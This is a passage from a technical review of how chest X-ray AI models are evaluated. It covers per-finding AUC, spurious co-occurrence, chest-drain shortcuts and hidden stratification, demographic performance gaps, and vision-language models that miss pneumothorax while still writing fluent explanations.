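|---|---|---|---|
| Small focal lesions, such as nodules | 0.786 | 0.821 | 0.035 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.892 | 0.915 | 0.023 |
| Atelectasis | 0.811 | 0.827 | 0.016 |
| Pneumonia | 0.825 | 0.837 | 0.012 |
| Consolidation | 0.828 | 0.837 | 0.009 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.912 | 0.916 | 0.004 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.000 |

The pattern fits the mechanism well. In the adult datasets, the median gain in mean AUC was about 0.01, less than a third of the gain for small lesions. However, the best result for each finding may come from a different model, so there may be no single model that achieves every number in a column.

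The choice of pretrained model also affected findings unevenly. At 512 pixels, DINOv3 beat DINOv2 by an average of 0.018 on pneumothorax and 0.012 on small lesions, but did worse by 0.003 on atelectasis and 0.002 on consolidation. The differences varied so much between datasets that the two small losses may be noise.

Raising the resolution from 224 to 512 pixels made each pass through the training data take 3.3 times as long on average, and going from 512 to 1,024 multiplied the time by another 6.2. The second increase significantly improved performance in only 2 of 15 comparisons, and one model's mean AUC on ChestX-ray14 fell from 0.800 to 0.734. The team didn't tune the training settings separately for each resolution, so better settings might avoid such losses. In a dataset of children's X-rays with three broad labels, raising the resolution didn't help much.

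A simpler test is to show radiologists the shrunken images. If they can no longer see a nodule that was clear at full size, the developer has good reason to try a higher resolution before anything else.

Sometimes the information a model needs to detect a finding is in another view. The winner of the 2023 CXR-LT challenge had an AP of 0.379 for fracture, against 0.289 for the next-best team, and 0.267 for nodule, against 0.204. Holste and colleagues suggest that the winner did better on these findings because it was the only team to explicitly combine frontal and side views. The winner also used 1,024-pixel images, but so did the weakest of the nine teams they describe, which scored 0.171 for fracture and 0.117 for nodule.

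### Findings that occur together

A model can score well on a finding by detecting its usual companion. Suppose that 80% of images with edema (fluid in the lung tissue) also show an effusion, compared with 20% of images without edema. A program that detects effusions perfectly and simply reuses that result as its edema score would have an AUC for edema of

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

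The first term covers pairs in which only the edema image has an effusion, and the second covers ties. The program can't recognise edema at all. Comparing only images with an effusion would reveal this, because its AUC on those images would be 0.5. The same comparison works for any two findings, as long as enough images show one without the other.

Labelling software can also create false associations between findings. Holste and colleagues found that every image labelled with pneumomediastinum (air in the central part of the chest) was also labelled "enlarged cardiomediastinum" (an outline of this region that is too wide). The word "mediastinum" had probably triggered the second label. In the hand-made labels, the share of pneumomediastinum cases with the second label was more than 60 percentage points lower. A network trained on the automatic labels would learn to report both findings whenever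 it detects either.

Adding training images that show one finding without the other can weaken a false link between the two. But some links are real. An effusion, for example, makes edema more likely in many patients, and a model that doesn't use this link may do worse on ordinary images.

### When learning one finding harms another

In a multi-label classifier, most layers serve all the findings. Training adjusts these shared layers a little at a time to reduce the total penalty. Let g₁ be the gradient for finding 1, meaning the direction in which changing the shared layers would raise its penalty fastest, and g₂ the gradient for finding 2. A small step of size s that reduces both penalties together changes the penalty for finding 1 by approximately

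−s × (g₁·g₁ + g₁·g₂)

The term g₁·g₁ is the improvement finding 1 would get from training on it alone. The term g₁·g₂ is positive if the two findings require similar changes to the network, so that learning one helps the other, and negative if they require opposite changes. Two findings that both depend on fine texture might help each other, while learning a finding that requires the network to ignore faint lines could worsen its performance on one that depends on them.

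In *Towards Generalizable Machine Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Multi-task learning*, Ghamizi, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues trained networks on CheXpert to recognise either one of seven pathologies or a pair of them, then tested the networks on images from other hospitals. The table shows how much adding a second pathology changed the AUC for a finding, compared with training on that finding alone.

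| Finding tested | Partner in training | Change on ChestX-ray14 | Change on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | Consolidation | +6.0% | +1.5% |
| Edema | Effusion | −15.7% | −0.9% |
| Pneumonia | Consolidation | +1.2% | +17.5% |
| Pneumothorax | Consolidation | +15.2% | −11.5% |
| Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | +15.5% | −19.3% |

The paper's introduction gives the range of changes as −10% to +10%, but the full results range from −24% to +18%. The average over all pairs was within 1% of zero on both datasets, so it would have hidden nearly all of this variation.

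Some of these differences may come from random variation in training rather than interference. All six partners improved pneumothorax detection on ChestX-ray14 and worsened it on PadChest. These comparisons all use the same pneumothorax-only model as their baseline, so one unusual baseline could produce the whole pattern. The team's count of 336 models implies one training run per combination, so the effect of a partner can't be separated from random variation.

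The changes were also much smaller on CheXpert itself. The AUC for edema there was about 1% lower with consolidation as its partner than with effusion, although consolidation was the better partner on both outside datasets. A developer who suspects interference should therefore train several models with the partner and several without it, and test them on images from another hospital.

The CXR-LT challenges provide a larger but less controlled test. Most of the training labels the organisers added in 2024 were rare. On the 26 labels from 2023, the top four teams of 2024 had mean APs of 0.370 to 0.373, almost the same as the 2023 winner's 0.372. The extra labels did no obvious harm on average. However, gains on some findings could have offset losses on others, and the test images differed between the two years.

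### Common findings dominate training

Ordinary training gives common findings more influence over the shared layers. For each image, it pushes the score for a finding by an amount equal to the difference between the predicted probability and the label (0 or 1). Early in training, a network may have learned little more than how common each finding is. If it gives every image a probability equal to the prevalence π, each positive image pushes by 1 − π and each negative by π. The average size of the push is then

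π × (1 − π) + (1 − π) × π = 2π(1 − π)

With the MIMIC-CXR prevalences, this is 0.36 for effusion and 0.033 for fracture, so effusion starts with about eleven times as much influence.

To test whether common findings are limiting how well the network learns to detect fracture, a developer can multiply the penalty for fracture errors by ten, change nothing else and train again. If fracture detection improves on both the training and validation images, the common findings were probably limiting it. If it improves only on the training images, the network is memorising a small number of fractures, and a larger penalty won't help.

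### Choosing the final version by the mean

Developers save a model many times during training and usually keep the version with the highest mean AUC on validation images. Qiu, for example, stopped training when this mean had not improved for eight epochs (passes through the training data). But the AUCs for different findings don't all peak at the same epoch. Suppose that between epochs 6 and 12, the AUC rises from 0.940 to 0.950 for effusion and from 0.900 to 0.925 for cardiomegaly, but falls from 0.780 to 0.755 for nodule. The mean rises from 0.873 to 0.877, so the developer keeps the epoch 12 version, which is worse at detecting nodules.

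Plotting each finding's validation AUC by epoch reveals the problem with almost no extra work. The developer could then keep the version with the best mean AUC among those that meet a minimum AUC for nodule. This slightly lowers the AUC for effusion and cardiomegaly. The method also works poorly for very rare findings. If hernia was as common in Qiu's validation set as in the training set, the validation set had about 14 cases. At an AUC of 0.9, the standard error would be about 0.055, so the apparent best epoch for hernia might be mostly due to chance.

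### Reweighting and synthetic images

Lower thresholds, discussed earlier, catch more cases without any retraining, but they can't improve the ranking of images. For that, the usual remedy is to change the loss, the formula for the training penalty. A weighted loss multiplies the penalty for rare findings or for positive images. An asymmetric loss reduces the penalty for negatives that the model already scores low. In a simple version, a negative image with predicted probability p has the penalty

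−p^γ × log(1 − p)

With γ = 2, a negative with a predicted probability of 0.1 keeps only 1% of its ordinary penalty, while one with a predicted probability of 0.9 keeps 81%. The total penalty from thousands of easy negatives then no longer outweighs the penalty from a few positives.

In the 2023 challenge, the top five teams all reweighted their losses. Their mean APs on the rarest findings average 0.236, compared with 0.169 for the other four teams that Holste and colleagues describe. They also scored higher on common findings, at 0.482 versus 0.454, so reweighting did not appear to hurt performance on those. But the teams also differed in network, resolution and training data. In a controlled experiment by Pham and colleagues, extra weight on rare findings barely changed the miss rate on MIMIC-CXR.

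The clearest cost is calibration. If positives have weight w, a network that fits the weighted loss perfectly will turn a true probability of q into

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With a weight of 99, a patient with a 1% chance of fracture gets a score of 0.50. The developer then has to recalibrate the scores.

Some teams instead generated synthetic X-rays of rare findings. The 2024 winner generated 100 for each rare disease and reached a mean AP of 0.136 on the rarest group. The next two teams, which reweighted their losses, scored 0.133 and 0.136. In 2023, the team that generated images of rare findings scored 0.179 on the rarest group, below all five teams that reweighted. Synthetic images are a plausible substitute for reweighting, but the challenges don't show that they work better.

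### Learning from reports

Report-based pretraining teaches a network to match X-rays with their reports before, or instead of, training it on labels. It can help with rare findings because reports mention many things that no label list includes. In the 2026 CXR-LT challenge, six findings had no training labels, including scoliosis and goitre (an enlarged thyroid). According to *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, the winner still reached a mean AUC of 0.807 and a mean AP of 0.432 on these findings, whereas teams with AUCs near 0.5 had APs of about 0.17. The same team won on the 30 findings with training labels, with a mean AP 0.10 above the runner-up's. Dong and colleagues conclude that models trained on images and text do better on both tasks, but that rare findings remain difficult when the images come from several hospitals.

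A model can have a higher average AUC without being better at every finding. *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 37 tasks, each to detect one finding. It used six public datasets from four countries and ranked the models on each task by the sum of AUC and AP. Some models couldn't score every finding, so it also compared all eight on 11 shared tasks.

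| Model | Learned from | Tasks covered | First places, all tasks | First places, shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVL | Images and text | 24 | 14 | 7 |
| BioViL-T | Images and text | 37 | 8 | 0 |
| CheXzero | Images and text | 37 | 5 | 0 |
| ResNet | Labels | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| DenseNet | Labels | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| MedKLIP | Images and text | 24 | 3 | 2 |
| PsPG | Images and text | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| X-Raydar | Labels | 16 | 0 | 0 |

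No model ranked first on every task. MAVL, which learned from descriptions of each disease's shape, location and texture, was the strongest overall, but it can't score anything outside its 24 labels. BioViL-T and CheXzero ranked first only on findings that at least one other model couldn't score.

On the shared tasks, MAVL had a mean AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for DenseNet and 0.78 for ResNet, but the older networks had the best AP for hernia and fracture. A hospital that replaced one of them with MAVL because of its higher average might get worse fracture alerts. The alerts could also improve, since MAVL was the best model for fracture on separate images from Chinese hospitals, with an AUC of 0.97.

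Two of the weaker results may have technical causes. CheXzero divides a 224-pixel image into only 7 by 7 patches, which Xu and colleagues suspect makes it less sensitive to subtle findings. X-Raydar had a mean AUC of 0.36 on the Chinese images, so far below chance that its outputs could have been reversed or matched to the wrong labels. Checking for such an error makes sense before retraining any model with an AUC well below 0.5.

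### A separate model for one finding

A specialist model avoids interference from other findings and can have its own resolution, loss function and stopping point. But it misses whatever it might have learned from related findings, and every additional model takes time to train, run and maintain.

The evidence for specialist models is mixed. The third-placed team in 2023 averaged three models, one trained on common findings, one on rare findings and one on all of them. In a summary table by Holste and colleagues, this team has the best mean AP on the rarest findings, 0.246. Going by their results for single findings, however, that figure belongs to the second-placed team, and the third-placed team scored 0.227. Both teams had an overall mean AP of 0.354. The third-placed team did slightly better on pneumothorax (0.549 to 0.533) but worse on pneumoperitoneum (0.261 to 0.316). Pneumoperitoneum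 is free air in the abdomen, often from a perforated bowel, and can be an emergency.

Ghamizi and colleagues compared their best pair for each pathology with a network trained on all the CheXpert pathologies. On another hospital's images, the pairs did better on cardiomegaly, edema and effusion but worse on the other four. The largest loss was on pneumothorax, with an AUC of 0.682 for the pair and 0.738 for the full network. The pairs used a different type of network and less training data, so narrower training may not be the cause of these differences.

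If a new version improves on most findings but gets worse at pneumothorax, the developer can take the pneumothorax score from a specialist model or the old version, and all other scores from the new one. The other findings keep the new version's accuracy, but the hospital has to run two models on every image.

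## Looking for failures inside a single finding

A model's AUC for pneumothorax is itself an average. The positive images may include thin rims of air and fully collapsed lungs, standing patients and bedridden ones, new cases and cases already under treatment. If the model ranks every subtype against the same negative images,

AUC for the finding = w₁ × AUC₁ + w₂ × AUC₂ + ...

where each w is a subtype's share of the positives. If a subtype makes up 10% of the positives and its AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.65, the AUC for the finding falls by only 0.03.

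Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label contains unmarked subtypes, and a model can do badly on one of them with little effect on the overall score. They expected this to happen with subtypes that are rare, hard to see or often mislabelled, or that lack a giveaway feature shared by most other images with the label.

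### The chest drain

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many pneumothorax images in the public datasets were taken after this treatment, so they show a tube as well as air. The tube is bright and the edge of the lung is faint, so a network can reduce its training penalty by learning to detect tubes. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. This one is dangerous because the patients who need an alert are those who haven't been diagnosed yet and so have no drain.

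Oakden-Rayner discovered the problem by looking through the errors of a CheXNet copy on ChestX-ray14. Many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. After labelling the test images, the team found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. (With an 80% share, the formula above would give 0.91 overall, so the three calculations probably used different sets of images.)

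Newer models have the same weakness. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight foundation models and a conventional network, SegFormer, on a public pneumothorax dataset. It also analyzed the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces separately, 457 with a chest tube and 138 without. The table shows results for some of the models after further training on this task.

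| Model | AUC, all images | Sensitivity, small with tube | Sensitivity, small without tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | 0.965 | 92% | 59% |
| MedImageInsight | 0.959 | 96% | 72% |
| CheXagent | 0.958 | 93% | 45% |
| RAD-DINO | 0.924 | 94% | 38% |
| SegFormer | 0.887 | 91% | 46% |

All of these pneumothoraces are small, so size doesn't explain the gap. The models were also poor at outlining the air, with or without a tube, which suggests that the tube helped them classify the image but not find the disease. The figures in the last column are imprecise because each is the median of five test sets with about 28 such cases each. For RAD-DINO, the interval runs from 32% to 72%.

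Before the further training, all eight foundation models had sensitivities of 44–58% on small pneumothoraces without a tube, so they missed about half of the small untreated cases. Li and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, which is too harsh, because a sensitivity of 50% amounts to guessing only if the model also flags half of the negative images.

### A small gap in MedCLIP

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller difference. They left MedCLIP, a network trained on X-rays and reports, unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output to detect pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14.

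| Test images | Positives | Negatives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| With drain | 1,692 | 10,494 | 0.840 |
| Without drain | 973 | 12,437 | 0.812 |
| All | 2,665 | 22,931 | 0.839 |

The result is mildly reassuring. The model ranks pneumothorax cases above the others almost as well among patients without a drain as among those with one. The gap of 0.028 might be partly due to chance, because the test set has about nine images per patient.

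But the small gap doesn't show that MedCLIP doesn't use drains. Each row has its own negatives, so every image in the first row supposedly has a drain, and detecting drains can't help the model there. The shortcut would appear in comparisons between the rows. Suppose the AUC were 0.92 for positives with a drain against negatives without one, and 0.70 for positives without a drain against negatives with one. The overall AUC would still be 0.839.

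The drain labels are also doubtful. People labelled the positives, but a network trained only on pneumothorax images labelled the negatives, and it marked 46% of those negatives as having drains. In the dataset used by Li and colleagues, 11% of the negatives have a tube. Pedersen and colleagues print three images labelled "no drain" that show one, but they picked these as oddities, so the examples don't indicate how common the error is. Mixing up images with and without drains would tend to shrink any real gap between the two groups.

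An earlier test of MedCLIP and five similar models suggests the opposite. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found that five of the six did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 in adjusted average precision. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset. Part of the difference may come from prevalence, since positives are more common among images with drains and the adjustment may not fully remove that effect.

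### An audit of a 124-finding system

A developer can try to prevent the shortcut by labelling drains as a separate finding. Annalise CXR, a commercial program, was trained to detect 124 findings, including drains, fractures and air under the skin. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested it on 2,557 studies labelled by three chest radiologists. They set a margin of 0.05 for the loss in AUC and adjusted the confidence intervals for the number of comparisons.

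| Group | Simple pneumothoraces | AUC | Difference from all studies (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 166 | 0.981 | |
| No drain | 65 | 0.986 | +0.005 (−0.002 to +0.011) |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 | +0.002 (−0.003 to +0.006) |
| No fracture | 130 | 0.979 | −0.001 (−0.005 to +0.003) |
| Not upright | 64 | 0.968 | −0.013 (−0.030 to +0.001) |

Every group passed. The program also had an AUC of at least 0.995 in every group for tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe aside, but there were only 49 cases.

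The largest drop was for patients who were not upright, the only one of these characteristics that the program was not trained to detect as a finding. Seah and colleagues take this as circumstantial evidence that labelling the others helped. A simpler explanation is that air is harder to see when a patient lies down. The result needs confirmation elsewhere, because most of the team worked for the manufacturer and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

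The audit also doesn't test the threshold. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.965 both for X-rays with drains and for those without, but a drain raises every score by one standard deviation. At a shared threshold, the model could then detect 96% of the pneumothoraces with a drain and only 78% of those without. Evaluators should therefore report each group's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, as well as its AUC.

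### Patient groups

The distinction between ranking and thresholds also matters for patient groups. Underdiagnosis means labelling a patient who has a finding as healthy. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models were more likely to underdiagnose patients who were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) audited an early foundation model for chest X-rays in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. They trained classifiers on its output and measured Youden's index at a shared threshold. For pleural effusion, the index was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. For "no finding", it was 6.8–7.8% lower for women. A conventional network trained on the same images had smaller gaps and performed better overall.

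Later foundation models have not consistently narrowed the gaps. *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI* (Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues) measured how much more often models wrongly reported "no finding" in one group than in another. The table shows this gap between Black and White patients, using labels produced by rule-based software and by a language model.

| Model | Gap, rule-based labels | Gap, language-model labels |
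|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.085 | 0.068 |
| Google's CXR Foundation | 0.066 | 0.054 |

Changing the labels narrowed the gap more than replacing the conventional network with either foundation model. Better labels may have improved the training, the scoring or both.

Results for single findings are just as mixed. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared three ways of adapting RAD-DINO. The most elaborate raised the AUC for every finding, but its effect on the gaps varied:

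- For pneumonia, the AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.855, but the gaps between racial groups widened.
- For lung lesion, the AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.817 and the racial gap narrowed.
- For pneumothorax, the AUC rose from 0.886 to 0.940 and the gaps barely changed.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, offer an explanation for many racial gaps. They trained 117 classifiers, one for each combination of nine image networks and 13 findings, and gave each a single threshold. Within each of two US hospitals, they found no significant racial difference in AUC for any classifier, but false alarm rates differed significantly for 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 negative images at the first hospital and 6 at the second. Groups with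 fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases.

This suggests adjusting thresholds before retraining, much as Pham and colleagues did when they chose thresholds for the group with the most missed cases. It doesn't prove that the models rank all groups equally well, because at the first hospital an AUC gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests.

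Combining data from different hospitals can also create misleading gaps between patient groups. On the pooled data, the RAD-DINO classifier wrongly flagged pneumothorax in 34% of negative images from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients. But all the Hispanic patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients came from the other, so part of this gap may be due to differences between the hospitals.

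Age is harder to deal with. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant age differences in AUC within hospitals for 64 of the 117 classifiers, so new thresholds alone wouldn't fix them. Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, in *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, also found the largest gaps between age groups, with rates of missed abnormalities differing by up to 28 percentage points. Older patients have more disease and more devices, which may make their images harder to classify.

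Two remedies show some promise. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, reduced age gaps in underdiagnosis by removing information about age, sex and race from the network's output before training the classifier. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, pretraining on synthetic images reduced the largest underdiagnosis gap between groups defined by sex and race from 0.260 to 0.210 on MIMIC-CXR, although the confidence intervals overlap.

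### Listing and labelling subtypes

An evaluator should list the subtypes with a radiologist before seeing any results. A reasonable starting list would be:

| Finding | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Small, large or tension; drain or no drain; upright or lying down |
| Pleural effusion | Small or large; upright or lying down |
| Nodule | Diameter; in clear lung or behind the heart, a rib or the diaphragm |
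| Consolidation | Small patch or whole lobe; alone or with an effusion |
| Cardiomegaly | Borderline or marked; PA or AP view; pacemaker or none |
| Fracture | Hairline or displaced; new or old; rib or collarbone |

Next, radiologists label size, severity, view and devices on the positive images and on a random sample of negatives. The negatives are needed to test whether chest drains cause false alarms. For pneumothorax, the evaluator computes one AUC using positives and negatives without drains, and a second using the same positives and negatives with drains. A much lower second AUC suggests that the model relies on drains.

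Software can label devices with less human effort, but its labels need checking. The drain detector in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, so the researchers kept only its most confident labels, which probably leaves out the least visible drains. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) had 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy, but these were measured on a dataset with drain labels only for pneumothorax cases. If 3% of images without pneumothorax show a drain, about half of the drains reported in those images by a detector with 100% sensitivity and 97% specificity will be false positives.

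Each subtype then gets its own row in the results, with the number of positives, the number detected and a confidence interval.

### Searching for subtypes nobody listed

A radiologist can look through the missed cases and false alarms for a common feature, as Oakden-Rayner did. Clustering speeds this up by grouping images that a network represents similarly, and the evaluator then looks for groups with many errors. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the high-error group had chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On limb X-rays, the method barely separated the known subtypes.

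Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, grouped 22,281 CheXpert test images into 15 clusters to examine a cardiomegaly model. The table compares some of these clusters with ordinary groups based on X-ray view.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA view | 59% | 93% | 0.90 |
| AP view | 46% | 94% | 0.85 |
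| Cluster: mostly high scores | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Cluster: PA view, pacemakers | 77% | 76% | 0.87 |
| Cluster: men with high body mass index | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |
| Cluster: no clear common feature | 22% | 96% | 0.82 |

The clusters show much larger differences in sensitivity, partly because the method uses the model's own scores as well as the images, and so tends to group high-scoring images together. If every image in a group scores above the threshold, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is zero, whatever the images show. Only the high-score cluster had a significantly different AUC. Using a different network to represent the images also produced different groups.

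A cluster therefore needs further investigation. A radiologist should look for a feature its images share, such as a pacemaker, and the evaluator should then test the model on new images chosen for that feature. If nobody can find a shared feature, Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending images from the cluster to a specialist and keeping the cluster as a difficult test for later versions of the model.

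### When to stop splitting

Dividing 200 pneumothoraces by three sizes, two positions and the presence of a drain creates 12 groups with an average of 17 cases. Groups that small provide little information, even if the model detects 80% of the cases in each:

| Positives | Detected | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38–96% |
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74–85% |

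Askari and Golnari include a finding in a group's average only if the group has at least 20 positive images for it. Twenty images are a sensible minimum for reporting a percentage, but too few to support most conclusions. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points requires about 60 positive images, and more if several come from the same patient.

Even a large group can contain too few positive cases to measure sensitivity well. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of clustering, found a group of 738 skin lesions on which a cancer classifier was 5% accurate. The group's 721 harmless lesions are enough to establish that false alarms were common, but its 17 cancers give only a rough estimate of sensitivity.

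Splitting further also makes the worst group look worse by chance. At the first hospital studied by Lotfinia and colleagues, the median gap in AUC between the best and worst racial groups was 0.060, but chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.046.

Evaluators should usually split cases by one characteristic at a time and combine two only for a clinical reason, such as checking small pneumothoraces without a drain. They can merge neighbouring size groups if they set the rule in advance, but they shouldn't merge a dangerous subtype with a safer one to reach a minimum count. If there are only five tension pneumothoraces, they should report the number detected, call the subtype untested and leave out the percentage until they have collected more cases.

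## Testing models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Asked whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, it may reply "yes" or "no", or it may draft a whole report. It usually gives no score, so an evaluator can't rank the images or move a threshold, and can calculate only one sensitivity and one specificity for each finding.

It is still possible to compute an AUC from yes-or-no answers by counting every pair of images with the same answer as a tie. The result is

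AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

This number, also known as balanced accuracy, is 0.5 for a model that always gives the same answer. It isn't comparable with the AUC of a classifier that gives graded scores. For example, the pneumothorax program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 but an AUC of about 0.965.

Some evaluators get a score by asking the model how confident it is. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) showed commercial models 1,500 CheXpert images for each of three findings, half of them positive. They treated an answer of "absent" with 70% confidence as a 30% probability that the finding was present.

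| Finding | GPT-5.4: AUC | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AUC | Gemini 2.5 Pro: sensitivity | Gemini 2.5 Pro: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.859 | 29% | 0.760 | 92% | 45% |
| Edema | 0.836 | 4% | 0.745 | 97% | 24% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.883 | 42% | 0.770 | 67% | 80% |

GPT-5.4 ranked the images better on all three findings, with a specificity of at least 97%, but it labeled only 4% of the edema cases positive. A doctor who read only the model's answers would miss nearly all the edema cases, though flagging images at a lower stated confidence would catch more.

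### Two models that detected no pneumothorax

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five open models on ChestX-ray14. They sampled 72 images for every combination of two sexes, three age bands, seven findings and two labels (present or absent). This gave 6,048 questions, with 432 positive and 432 negative images per finding. They asked the models whether there was evidence of the finding and told them to start with "Yes" or "No" and then explain briefly.

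MedVLM-R1 answered "no" to almost 99% of the questions. The table shows the other four models, with accuracy over all questions in the first row and sensitivity in the rest.

| | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall accuracy** | **69.8%** | **62.0%** | **53.4%** | **51.8%** |
| Atelectasis | 95% | 63% | 48% | 2% |
| Cardiomegaly | 74% | 51% | 12% | 29% |
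| Effusion | 79% | 70% | 1% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 60% | 59% | 64% | 40% |
| Mass | 46% | 62% | 1% | 3% |
| Nodule | 43% | 54% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Pneumothorax | 38% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

Someone choosing by accuracy would pick MedGemma, which missed 62% of the pneumothoraces, over Lingshu, which missed 33%. Averaged over the seven findings, the two models detected almost the same share of positives (62% and 61%). MedGemma was more accurate because it raised fewer false alarms, on about 22% of negatives compared with 37% for Lingshu. MedGemma's false alarm rate also varied widely between findings, at 68% of the negatives for atelectasis but only about 5% for pneumothorax.

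HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces, so their true sensitivity is probably below 1%. They still wrote fluent explanations. For one X-ray with a pneumothorax, HuatuoGPT-Vision described well-expanded lungs and a mediastinum in its normal central position. The prompt required the answer first, so the model wrote each explanation after it had already answered "no". A detailed explanation is therefore poor evidence that the answer depended on the image.

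### Prompts, image size, model size and labels

Kale and Bajwa checked several simpler explanations for the failure. They tried four prompts, including one that demanded a one-word answer and one that assigned the model the role of a clinician. Qwen2.5-VL detected no pneumothorax with any of them. With the one-word prompt, HuatuoGPT-Vision's sensitivity rose to 79% for nodule and 69% for effusion, but only to 6% for pneumothorax. False alarms rose by about as much as sensitivity, so the prompt made the model answer "yes" more often, but the result is not evidence that it could recognise nodules.

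Image size made no difference to Qwen2.5-VL, which missed all 100 pneumothoraces tested at both 512 and 1,024 pixels. The presence of other findings did not explain the failure either, since neither model detected any of the 210 cases labelled with pneumothorax alone.

Increasing model size improved pneumothorax detection in MedGemma but hardly at all in Qwen2.5-VL. MedGemma's sensitivity rose from 38% to 57% when it grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network). When Qwen2.5-VL grew from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, it detected 19 of the 432 cases, and its balanced accuracy was still only 0.516.

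To rule out label errors, Kale and Bajwa repeated the test with 432 positives and 432 negatives from SIIM-ACR, a dataset in which radiologists outlined each pneumothorax. Lingshu detected 86% of the cases with false alarms on 25% of the negatives, and MedGemma detected 47% with false alarms on 5%. HuatuoGPT-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and MedVLM-R1 detected none, even among the 144 largest pneumothoraces. Mislabelling is therefore very unlikely to explain their misses. The results are weaker evidence about other hospitals, because SIIM-ACR's images come from the same NIH collection as ChestX-ray14.

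### Evidence from inside the models

A model can answer "no" even if its internal values distinguish positive from negative images. Kale and Bajwa looked for such a distinction in two ways. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer, which gives a score for ranking images. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal values whether the image shows a pneumothorax. The table shows the AUC for each method.

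| Model | First-word score, ChestX-ray14 | Probe, ChestX-ray14 | Probe, ChestX-ray14 positives without a drain | Probe, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
| Lingshu | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

Kale and Bajwa conclude that the two failing models represent pneumothorax internally but suppress it in the answer. The SIIM-ACR results support this, since the probes scored 0.72 and 0.75, well above chance. The signal in Qwen2.5-VL was also strongest in an early layer and faded toward the output.

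The drain-free results, however, suggest that the probes may have been detecting chest drains. On positive images without a drain, the probes on both failing models did worse than chance, although there were only 92 such images and a model had labelled the drains. Kale and Bajwa treat SIIM-ACR as decisive because its outlines confirm that air is present, but the outlined images may also contain drains, so the probe could be detecting drains there too. Removing the direction in the internal values that best predicted a drain changed the probes' AUCs by at most 0.067, which supports Kale and Bajwa's view.

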